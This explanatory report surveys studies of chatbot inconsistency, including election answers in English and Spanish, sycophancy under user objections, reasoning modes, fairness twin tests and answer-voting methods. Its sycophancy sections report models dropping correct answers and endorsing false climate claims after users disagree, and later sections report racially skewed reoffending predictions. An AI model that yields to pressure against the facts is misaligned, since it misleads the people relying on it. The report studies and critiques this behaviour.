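Fact-checkers at Full Fact, a British charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact calls a chatbot consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and when someone asks in a different way. The fact-checkers found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

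They also found that chatbots presented outdated information as current and described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such errors don't count as inconsistency if a chatbot repeats them every day.

Sometimes the right answer changes. Early in 2026, Arizona moved that year's primary election from August 4 to July 21, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). A chatbot that gave August 4 when asked in December and July 21 when asked in June would have been right to change its answer. In June, Meta's Muse Spark still gave August 4.

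An answer can also change when neither the facts nor the model has changed, because most chatbots sample their text, and some variation remains even at temperature zero. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on 80% of runs, independently each day. It will be wrong on about 14 of 70 days, and it will switch between right and wrong from one day to the next 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A new model would more likely produce a lasting change, such as five weeks of right answers followed by five weeks of wrong ones. Asking once a day can reveal a lasting change, but researchers would have to ask several times a day to distinguish a one-day change from random variation.

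Some lasting changes follow updates. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler says that the third version of Grok promoted fringe views on climate in a way that earlier versions had not. When a reporter asked about this, Grok replied that its developer, xAI, had taken steps to make it politically neutral. Chatbots generate such explanations the same way as any other text, so Grok's reply is weak evidence of what xAI did.

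News events may have a similar effect. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 US presidential election. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less strongly with almost every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers caution that the news didn't necessarily cause these shifts. A news event doesn't itself change a model's weights, so it could affect answers only through an update, a web search or other text in the prompt.

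Marketing companies have also studied how chatbot answers vary, because their clients want chatbots to recommend them. Rand Fishkin, who runs the marketing-software company SparkToro, examined 2,961 requests for brand recommendations. The same list almost never appeared twice, but some brands appeared consistently. To see how both can be true, suppose a chatbot always names the same three brands, adds two chosen at random from ten others, and shuffles the list. There are 45 possible pairs and 120 possible orders, so the chance that two lists are identical is 1 in 5,400, even though the same three brands appear in every list.

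Fishkin's article inspired a live tracker on Detailed, a search-marketing site owned by the marketing-software company Ahrefs. The tracker uses only the last few days of answers, because over a longer period model updates and new search results would also change them. Companies like these have an interest in the outcome, since they can sell measurements of a brand's visibility only if the measurements are fairly stable.

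People who ask a question once can't see this variation, and a chatbot's tone is unlikely to reveal it. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an audit in which five chatbots answered 250 health questions in total. They consistently sounded certain, offered few caveats and declined to answer only twice. The audit measured the quality of single answers, so it doesn't show how often a patient would get different advice by asking again.

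### The same question in English and Spanish

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online disinformation. In June 2026 they tested six models on questions about voting in ten US states. For each state they wrote 15 questions that an ordinary voter might ask and 5 that contained a false or misleading claim, then put all of them to each model in English and in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. They checked the answers to the ordinary questions against reference answers based on official sources:

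| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions: accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Ordinary questions: outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |
| Misleading claims: refuted | 91% | 89% |

About 64% of the 16-point fall in the first row came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. An English and a Spanish answer to the same question can therefore both be true even though only one is safe to follow.

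All six models did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so some of the differences are random. With 900 ordinary answers in each language, chance alone would rarely produce an overall gap of more than about 5 points. But GPT-5.5 gave only 150 answers in each language, so its 7-point gap could be due to chance.

The averages don't show how often the English and Spanish results differed on the same question. If a model fully answered in English every question it fully answered in Spanish, the results differed on 16% of questions. If the two sets of fully answered questions overlapped as little as possible, the results differed on 74%. Finding the true figure would require comparing the two answers to each question.

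The researchers' partial explanations include literal translation, which sometimes confused electoral terms, such as those for polling places and county election offices. ISD also reports de la Fuente's suggestion that fewer sources are available in Spanish. But the models cited similar kinds of sources in both languages, mostly government pages for the ordinary questions. A model that finds an English page can also translate it. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, audited six chatbots and found that they relied heavily on English-language sources even for questions about news in other languages.

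How often a model searches may matter more. When answers to ordinary questions cited no source, only a third were complete, and in Spanish less than a tenth were. On the misleading questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no links. Skipping the search may not have caused the omissions, since the questions a model answers without searching may differ from the others. To isolate the effect of language, researchers could turn off the search and supply the same official page with both versions of a question. Li and colleagues' multiple-choice tests suggest that language would still have some effect, because moving the correct answer to a different letter changed GPT-5.2's accuracy far more in Chinese than in English.

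UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London presented their report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, in November 2026. According to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News story republished by Global Issues, models averaged 88.6% accuracy in English and about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili.

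The two studies' results probably differ because they asked for different things. Basic climate science is the same everywhere, and many Spanish texts explain it. ISD asked about local rules, many of which had recently changed, and marked an answer down if it left out an exception. The small gap on misleading election claims fits this explanation, since fact-checkers and the press have written a great deal about the best-known ones.

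The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* notes that chatbots were already giving inconsistent answers across languages before the 2024 European election, and that following some of their answers would have invalidated a person's vote. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) studied answers to news questions in 14 languages and found that chatbots routinely misrepresented the news in all of them.

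### The same rule in different questions

ISD's audit also found variation within a single language. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write a four-digit identification number on their ballot. In 2026 a ballot without the number can still count, because officials can check the signature instead. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the number, and 4 of those explained the signature check.

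Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in the laboratory, where models sometimes failed to recall an answer that they could recognise among several options. A question that names the four-digit number gives the model a strong cue, and also something specific to search for. The audit can't separate these two explanations. It also doesn't show that the models contradicted themselves in every case, because a general answer about voting by mail has to leave something out. The clearest problem is the five answers that mentioned the number but not the signature check, since they could lead a voter to think that a ballot without the number won't count.

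De la Fuente and colleagues accessed five of the six models through an API, with web search turned on, and only Muse Spark through the company's own chatbot. The companies' apps may use different system prompts and extra safeguards for elections, so the audit only approximates what voters see.

### Objections to a correct answer

Users can also change an answer by disagreeing with it. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer toward what the user appears to believe or want. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues had a model answer a question and then challenged the answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment and two similar ones, in which chat models dropped between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording of the challenge.

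The UNESCO and University College London researchers tested 15 models on climate questions. When a model answered correctly, they challenged it in stages, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and then by presenting invented evidence. Every model changed some of its correct answers, and some models ended up endorsing false claims, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change. About eight in ten of these changes came at the first objection.

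EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that the challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, so that figure doesn't mean that models abandoned eight in ten of their correct answers. A model that started at 90% and lost 33 points would have abandoned about 37% of its correct answers, including roughly 29% at the first objection.

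The researchers used the stronger challenges only on answers that had survived the weaker ones, and those were probably the answers the models were least likely to change. The results therefore also don't show that simple disagreement is more persuasive than invented evidence. To compare the challenges fairly, the researchers would have to use each one first on a random share of the questions.

Challenge experiments, like those on order and wording, need a baseline. Yao and colleagues used the neutral message "Please give your final answer" as the baseline for the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

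ISD found that models refuted about nine in ten misleading claims, but it put each claim into an opening question and never argued with the reply. This may explain the apparent conflict with the climate results. Because of this method, De la Fuente and colleagues call their result a best-case scenario and warn that sycophancy could make answers worse in longer conversations.

### Pressure and firmness

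A model changes its answer when pressure from the user outweighs its initial confidence in that answer. The share of changed answers depends on both, so a model that changes fewer answers may just have been more confident in them at the start.

Yao and colleagues separate them using the token probabilities of the lettered options in a multiple-choice question. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the one that the user suggests:

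gap = log( p(own answer) / p(suggested answer) ).

They measure the gap with and without the suggestion. The push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks the gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

For example, suppose two models both say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a user suggests Sydney. For both models, the suggestion makes Sydney five times as likely relative to Canberra:

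| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of Canberra against Sydney, before | 2 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| Odds of Canberra against Sydney, after | 2 to 5 | 6 to 1 |
| Original gap | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Push | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Final answer | Sydney | Canberra |

The user influenced both models equally, but a count of changed answers would make only Model X look sycophantic, because it would leave out Model Y's drop in confidence from 97% to 86%.

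Yao and colleagues ran such tests on 13 versions of open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, some only pretrained and others also fine-tuned. A claim placed before the question influenced even the models that had only been pretrained, and a professor's claim influenced them more than one from an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Every fine-tuned version dropped its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from, at every level of firmness in the user's objection.

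A model that treats an objection as evidence should give up weakly held answers much more often than firmly held ones. But when the objection named another answer, most of the fine-tuned models gave up both kinds almost equally often. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance with the user, which seems the better explanation for these models. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current chatbots. It still helps explain why ISD and UNESCO could get such different results, because responding to a false claim in a question and responding to an objection to an answer appear to be different behaviours.

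The climate experiment counted changed answers, so it can't show whether the 15 models were easily influenced or had low confidence in some of their correct answers to begin with.

### When a change of answer is justified

A chatbot should change its answer in response to some objections, such as when a user supplies a relevant document, points out a mistake in the arithmetic or explains that the question meant something else. If the only new information is that the user disagrees, the right response depends on how likely the answer was to be correct and on how good users are at spotting mistakes.

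Suppose users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Out of 100 answers that each have a 90% chance of being right, 90 will be right and draw 18 objections, while 10 will be wrong and draw 8. Of the 26 answers that draw an objection, 18 are right, or 69%, so the chatbot should become less confident but keep its answer. If each answer had only a 60% chance of being right, 44 would draw an objection and only 12 of those would be right, so the chatbot should reconsider.

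The climate researchers challenged only correct answers, so every change was a mistake. Their test can reveal that a model gives way too easily, but a model that ignored every objection would get a perfect score. A fair test also has to challenge wrong answers. Consider two invented models:

| | Right answers changed after an objection | Wrong answers changed after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 35% | 35% |
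| Model Q | 35% | 90% |

Model P changes its answer regardless of whether it was right. Model Q distinguishes between right and wrong answers fairly well, perhaps because it rechecks its reasoning. But if Model Q started with 90 right answers out of 100 and the user objected to every answer, it would lose about 32 right answers and gain at most 9. When most answers are already right, even a fairly discerning model can lose more right answers than it gains if it gives in to a third of mistaken objections.

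### Contradictions within long conversations

The University of Arizona's *Study*, a news release about an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, covers both kinds of challenge. The researchers held long conversations with seven models, all now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to accept false statements that the researchers kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. Four of the models corrected all of their errors when the researchers gave them a second chance.

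The perfect correction rate is less impressive than it sounds, because on true-or-false questions a model that always reversed its answer would also correct all of its errors. Interpreting the rate also requires knowing how often the same model abandons a right answer.

All seven models were more likely to accept false statements about obscure topics. The Arizona researchers infer that more training text on a topic makes a model more resistant. In Yao and colleagues' terms, the gap is probably smaller for obscure facts, so the same pressure changes more answers. This explanation doesn't quite fit Yao and colleagues' finding that an objection's firmness made little difference once it named an alternative, but they tested short multiple-choice exchanges, while the Arizona researchers repeated claims over long conversations.

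DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest model to persuade, mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically. The researchers couldn't reliably interpret those answers, so its rank is weak evidence of how persuadable it was.

Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again in a single conversation, which the researchers call reverberation. Marvin Slepian, a cardiologist and the study's senior author, warns that a doctor or soldier relying on such a model could get opposite advice depending on when they asked.

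This seems to conflict with Goldstein's expectation that answers within one conversation will agree. But the context contains the user's false statement, repeated many times, as well as the model's earlier answers. The model may then be almost equally likely to agree with the user or with its last answer, and a small change in wording or a random draw could decide between them.

The researchers could separate the effect of random draws from that of the growing conversation by saving a conversation at one point and generating the next reply many times. If some replies accepted the statement and others rejected it, chance alone could produce the reverberation. If the replies all gave the same answer, but that answer changed when the test was repeated later in the conversation, the added text would be the cause.

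## Trials of prompting and of reasoning before answering

Prompts are the easiest remedy to try, because they need no access to a model's weights. A prompt changes only the context, so it can remove a contradiction only if the added words make the consistent answer more likely. Irrelevant text can also change answers, as Batorski and colleagues found, so a fair trial compares a corrective prompt with other added text and with no added text.

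### Instructions and worked examples

The most direct prompt names a bias and tells the model to avoid it. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tried this on GPT-4, now an old model. They offered it gambles and worked out what guaranteed amount it treated as equally good as each one. Someone who cares only about the average payoff values a 10% chance of $50 at $5, and a risk-averse person values it at less.

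Telling GPT-4 to be risk averse, or not to be, barely changed its choices about gains. In choices about losses, the instructions made GPT-4 more cautious where the researchers expected it to take more risks. Asking it to reason step by step made little difference. A model can define a term correctly and still fail to apply it, which may be what happened here.

Ross and colleagues changed GPT-4's choices by giving it a single worked example. The examples they used illustrated risk aversion or loss aversion, so the trial shows how to give a model a bias, not how to remove one. When they supplied two examples together, one about a gain and one about a loss, GPT-4 mixed them up and its choices shifted less or not at all.

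Examples can also introduce a bias that nobody intended. Li and colleagues had models answer English multiple-choice questions with a bare letter or after thinking step by step, with and without five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy varied by as the researchers moved every correct answer from A to D:

| Model | Letter only | Step by step | Letter only, with examples | Step by step, with examples |
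|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Examples that gave only an answer letter made DeepSeek-V3.2 much more sensitive to answer position, as they had done with the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. Examples that included reasoning reduced this sensitivity to 1.7 points or less in three of these models but more than doubled it in GPT-5.2. Anyone who writes examples can at least spread the correct answers evenly over the letters, though that may not be enough.

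### Restating the question and arguing the other side

Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number shifts an estimate. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested a one-line instruction for seven models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Without the instruction, the anchor shifted answers by an average of 16.3% of the answer scale. Restating the numbers reduced this shift by 1.5 percentage points, or about a tenth.

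Answers improved on all five anchoring questions and in five of the seven models, but with so few questions the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Kraishan did not test a different added line for comparison, so the improvement may not be due to what the instruction said.

Another prompt asks the model to rewrite the question without its irrelevant details and then answer the result. This should work best if a separate conversation receives only the rewritten question, because otherwise the anchor is still in the context. The model also has to judge which details are irrelevant. In a request for a stock forecast, it could safely drop a remark about having had coffee, but a headline about the company is harder to judge. If the model keeps the headline in one conversation and drops it in another, rewriting has added an inconsistency.

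Asking a model to consider the opposite means asking why its first answer might be wrong. This makes sense because a language model continues its own text, and once it has stated an answer, it tends to go on to justify it. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) gives an example in which Claude correctly said that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 when it compared the digits first. When told to answer before reasoning, it chose 9.11 and then wrote a justification. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory replies to the answer-first and reasoning-first prompts on 7 of 30 questions.

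Xie then showed models both replies and asked for a final decision, which was more accurate than asking the question directly. But this method uses three requests instead of one, and in one of the first two the model already reasons before answering, so the improvement may not come from weighing the two replies. Asking a model to question its own answer could also make it abandon correct answers, as objections from users often do, so a trial has to count those losses too.

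Putting linked questions in one message lets a model make its answers consistent. This approach nearly eliminated the incoherence in Andrews and Sarkar's forecasts, but users can apply it only if they know in advance which questions are linked.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompts on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, all scored the same way. Eight of the models tested, including Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, ran without a built-in reasoning mode. Their accuracy averaged 48.3% when they were asked for only the answer, and between 52.2% and 53.0% with five prompts that asked for reasoning in different ways. A plain "Let me think step by step" did about as well as telling the model to make a plan or to reason as an engineer. Repeating the question lowered accuracy by about a percentage point, so a longer prompt was not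 enough to produce the gain.

The benefit disappeared in four models that reason by default. None of the five reasoning prompts changed their accuracy by more than about half a point. A prompt telling them to write a background document and then answer from it lowered their accuracy by almost 3 points.

Scoring could easily have distorted these comparisons. One prompt has the model invent and answer similar questions before answering the real one. Measured accuracy with this prompt changed by more than 30 points depending on whether the scoring program used the first or last answer in the reply. That difference is over six times the largest real gain from any prompt.

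Preet and colleagues asked each question once and measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the models contradicted themselves less. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of the answer's position in six of their eight models, did not change it in GPT-5.2 and increased it in DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the reduction may reflect better accuracy, which limits how much the answers can vary.

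### Instant and thinking modes

Many companies let users turn a model's reasoning on or off. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, used this to compare five models with themselves. Each judged 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode. Ten scenarios came in two wordings, and ten others in three versions that differed only in a person's nationality, religion, age or a similar characteristic:

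| Model | Rewordings with the same verdict (of 10), instant / thinking | Characteristic changed the verdict (of 10), instant / thinking | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 / 9 | 1 / 1 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 / 9 | 3 / 1 | 912 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 / 9 | 1 / 1 | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 / 9 | 2 / 1 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 / 10 | 2 / 1 | 2,639 |

Agreement between rewordings was already so high in instant mode that reasoning could hardly improve it, and ten pairs are too few to show whether the two small drops were due to chance. Madur recommends reasoning as a sensible default where fairness matters, because it reduced the effect of personal characteristics in three models and increased it in none. Across all five models, though, the number of affected scenarios fell only from 9 to 5 out of 50. The amount of "thinking" also varied, from a sentence or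 two in Claude to several pages in Qwen.

Madur found that reasoning brought the models closer together on 21 scenarios where they had disagreed in instant mode, but split them on four where they had been unanimous. Running instant mode again could produce some of both effects. If researchers select the cases with the most disagreement, it will tend to fall by chance on the next run, while any change in how the models compare on a unanimous case adds disagreement.

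### How reasoning repairs one contradiction and creates another

A much larger experiment points the other way. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, gave three open models with 32 billion parameters short profiles of real people. The models predicted whether each person earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would default on a credit card. Every profile had a twin that differed only in sex or race, so the two answers should have matched:

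| Without reasoning | Pairs | Answers match with reasoning | Answers differ with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers match | 40,716 | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Answers differ | 688 | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning resolved 90% of the disagreements that existed without it, but created disagreements in 8.6% of the pairs that had matched. Because nearly all pairs had matched, the number of disagreements rose from 688 to 3,576.

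To see how this happened, the researchers cut each chain of thought at ten points and made the model answer immediately. In the pairs where reasoning created a disagreement, the model typically kept its initial answer for one twin while its answer for the other shifted to the opposite, and it grew more confident in both. The average gap between the twins' probabilities of a "yes" rose from 2 percentage points without reasoning to 84 at the end. In the pairs where reasoning removed a disagreement, one answer shifted until it matched the other.

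Suppose a credit-card holder has paid late twice but owes very little. Without reasoning, the model might estimate a 45% chance of default for both twin questions and answer "no" twice. With reasoning, its chain for one twin might start with the late payments and end at a 95% chance of default, while its chain for the other starts with the small debt and ends at 5%. Each chain can be sensible on its own, but the answers conflict because the model writes each chain without seeing the other.

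Pan and colleagues treat the new disagreements as bias against one group. They point out that greedy decoding rules out random sampling as the cause. However, the reasoning might still change whenever any word in the prompt does. On the income task, for example, Qwen3-32B created 186 disagreements in which only the man got a "yes" and 176 in which only the woman did, which looks more like arbitrary variation than prejudice.

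QwQ-32B's predictions about reoffending are harder to excuse. In 269 of its new disagreements, the model predicted that only the non-white twin would reoffend, while in 82 it predicted that only the white twin would. Researchers could measure the model's general sensitivity to small changes by changing an irrelevant detail, such as a file number, in the same profiles.

This may also explain part of the conflict with Madur's results. The models that started out least consistent across personal characteristics improved, while two that had been perfectly consistent across rewordings became less so. Reasoning can improve consistency more in a model that often contradicts itself, and reduce it more in one that rarely does.

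### Longer reasoning

Kraishan tested whether more reasoning reduces bias, as it should if reasoning works by correcting a hasty first impression. The test used 30 business decisions, each in a neutral version and one designed to trigger a known human bias. Reasoning models shifted their answers between versions slightly more than similar models that did not reason. The difference averaged 3.1% of the answer scale and could be due to chance. No model shifted reliably less when it reasoned for longer.

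The score is flawed, however, because it counts any shift between the two versions as bias. Kraishan notes that someone who maximised the average payoff would also shift on the questions about loss aversion. Those questions contribute roughly a third of the total, so a model that used reasoning to choose the gamble with the highest average payoff would have scored as more biased.

Raising the limit on reasoning tokens doesn't always make a model reason more. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens whether Kraishan allowed it 1,024 or 8,192. Preet and colleagues raised the limit eightfold in four model families, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 2.1 points, partly because the models used no more than a fifth of the larger allowance.

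Other researchers let the length vary naturally and compare long chains with short ones. Their results conflict:

- In *BiasTrace* (2026), Qwen3 models were more likely to give a biased answer after a longer chain.
- In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), length explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether answers to tests of social bias were correct.
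- In *Value Leakage* (2026), longer chains from Claude Opus 4.7 went with less bias on eight of nine estimation questions.

None of these comparisons shows that length is the cause. In *Value Leakage*, models reasoned for longer and made more estimates when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold. Long chains therefore followed a "bad" first estimate more often than short chains did, so *Value Leakage* warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, found that models tend to reason excessively when their immediate guess conflicts with their later reasoning. A question with a tempting wrong answer could therefore cause both the long chain and the error.

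Reasoning can also entrench a first guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to near certainty, sometimes with invented supporting details. As further evidence, the paper reports that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the chain of reasoning at low effort but 17% of the way through at high effort. These percentages don't show that the guess came any earlier, because they also depend on the length of the chain. A guess at the 100th token is 46% of the way through a chain of 220 tokens but 17% of the way through one of 580.

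Extra reasoning also gives a model more chances to use irrelevant details. Techzine's *Thinking too long makes AI models dumber* reports that researchers at Anthropic found tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy, and that Claude was sensitive to irrelevant information.

Extended reasoning reduced position bias in Li and colleagues' tests, but its effect may depend on the task. Reasoning models used as judges in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) favoured the last option, especially when predicting which reply people would prefer. They were much steadier on factual questions, where reasoning can establish the answer. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialised reasoning model, showed a similar preference, so reasoning may not have caused it.

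### When a prompt is worth trying

Asking a model to reason before it answers is worth trying if it would otherwise reply at once. Turning on a model's reasoning mode, if it has one, may help more, but the benefit varies. In Preet and colleagues' tests, it added 12.7 points of accuracy for GPT-5.4 and only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. There is less evidence for a general instruction to be rational than for a prompt that addresses a known cause of error, such as one that supplies the counts a model keeps getting wrong.

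Users who care about consistency should test a prompt on their own questions, asking each version of a question several times with the prompt and several times without it. They should count the contradictions the prompt creates separately from those it removes, and also check accuracy. A small test can miss a real improvement. If a prompt cuts the share of contradictory pairs from 10% to 5%, users need about 430 pairs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming the two conditions use different questions.

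The same prompt can help one model and hurt another because their errors have different causes. Prompting a model to calculate helps if it answers too quickly, but a model that already calculates may only get another chance to make a mistake. A prompt's effect can also change when developers update a model. The instruction to think step by step doubled the effect of the correct answer's position in DeepSeek-V3.2 but cut it by about four fifths in DeepSeek-V4, so a prompt that worked on one version needs to be tested again on the next.

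## Trials of combining many answers

Users can collect several answers from a model and combine them, instead of trying to get one good answer. This doesn't require access to the model's weights either, but it takes more queries.

| Procedure | What to ask | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | The same question several times, at a temperature above zero | Keep the commonest answer |
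| Averaging probabilities | The same request for a probability several times | Take the mean |
| Combining orders or wordings | The same question with the options rotated or the words changed | Match the answers by content, not by letter, then vote or average |
| Polling models | The same question to several different models | Vote or average |
| Consistency repair | Several logically linked questions | Change the least certain answers until all of them can be true together |

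Papers often call majority voting "self-consistency". The name is misleading, because a vote steadies the final answer without making the model agree with itself.

An average of coherent forecasts is coherent, so averaging should help a model that gives different coherent forecasts each time it is asked. Averaging did little for GPT-OSS-120B, which repeated 95% of its forecasts exactly.

### Voting over repeated samples

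According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, solved 56.5% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems with a single chain of thought and 74.4% when the most common answer from 40 chains was used. Correct chains end in the same number, while mistaken ones often end in different numbers.

Whether voting picks the right answer depends on how much the wrong answers differ from each other, as well as how many there are. Suppose a model has answered a question 20 times, 8 times correctly, and a program picks nine of these answers at random and takes the most common one. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) calculates that the right answer wins 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong answers all differ, but only 20.5% of the time if they are all the same.

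On any one question, extra votes make the model's commonest answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) studies how this affects averages over many questions. For example, suppose a model is right on 85% of samples for half of a set of yes-or-no questions, and on 40% for the other half:

| Votes | Accuracy on the easier half | Accuracy on the harder half | Average |
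|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 21.3% | 60.6% |

Three votes are better than one here, but 15 are worse than either.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared single answers with votes over 64 samples on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, although it lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. The average rose because the gains, though fewer, were larger. A question that a model gets right on 5% of samples can lose at most 5 percentage points, while the largest gains were 66 and 70 points. The count of harmed questions therefore makes voting look worse than it was. Both models are small and old, and their single answers to these questions were wrong more often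 than right.

An answer that wins a vote narrowly may be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) tested votes among five sampled answers from small models and found that in 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. A user could treat such a result as no answer.

Even when a large majority of a model's answers agree, the majority answer can still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which graduate students put each question to a model 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered this error rate from 39% to 28%.

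Voting can help most when a model's errors vary between attempts, as GPT-6 Luna's did in Humanity's First Exam. GPT-6.2 Astra made few errors there and repeated nearly all of them, so voting could hardly have improved its results.

### Combining option orders

Repeating a question with its options in the same order can't remove a bias that the order causes. *Bits or permutations?* gives an example of changing the order instead, using Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model whose weights the researchers had rounded to 4 bits each. They asked it which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, and rotated the four options so that each came first once. The model chose A every time, so each option got one vote, including the correct answer, "flashlights and extra batteries".

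The vote was tied, so the researchers averaged each option's probabilities. Flashlights and batteries, the right answer, averaged 38%, and the next option averaged 24%. Each option was listed as A once, so the model's preference for A helped them all about equally, and its weaker preference for the right answer decided the result.

The same procedure can settle on a wrong answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a weight of 4, Canberra 3, and Melbourne and Perth 1 each, but doubles the weight of whichever city is at A:

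| A | B | C | D | Weights | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | 6, 4, 1, 1 | Canberra |
| Perth | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | 2, 3, 4, 1 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | Perth | Canberra | Sydney | 2, 1, 3, 4 | Sydney |
| Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Canberra | 8, 1, 1, 3 | Sydney |

Sydney wins by three votes to one. The model's only right answer came from its bias toward A, so removing the bias makes the answer stable but wrong.

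Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, sets out when this kind of bias cancels exactly. Suppose the score of option i at letter j is

score(i, j) = c(i) + b(j),

where c(i) depends only on the option and b(j) only on the letter. Over a full set of rotations, every option appears once at every letter, so averaging the logarithms of the probabilities adds the same amount to each option and leaves their ranking to c. Real models fit this formula only roughly, because the effect of a letter can depend on the question or on the neighbouring options.

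### Dividing out a letter preference, or adding the reverse order

In October 2026, Ok and colleagues compared two corrections that take less computation on their open models. Prior correction first estimates how much probability a model gives each letter regardless of the option beside it, by asking 5% of the questions with the options in every rotation. It then divides that preference out of the model's probabilities for the other questions, which need only one query each. In the Australian example, it would halve the weight of whichever option is listed as A.

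The other correction runs each question twice, once with the options in a given order and once with them reversed, then multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. An option at A in one order is at D in the other, so a steady preference for early letters cancels out. A preference for A and D over B and C remains, because the reversal only swaps A with D and B with C.

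The table shows the results for benchmarks with at least three options. The accuracy gap is the difference between placing every correct answer at the best letter and at the worst:

| Method | Accuracy gap between letters | Pairs of models that swap rank | Change in accuracy | Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
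| Prior correction | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and its reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

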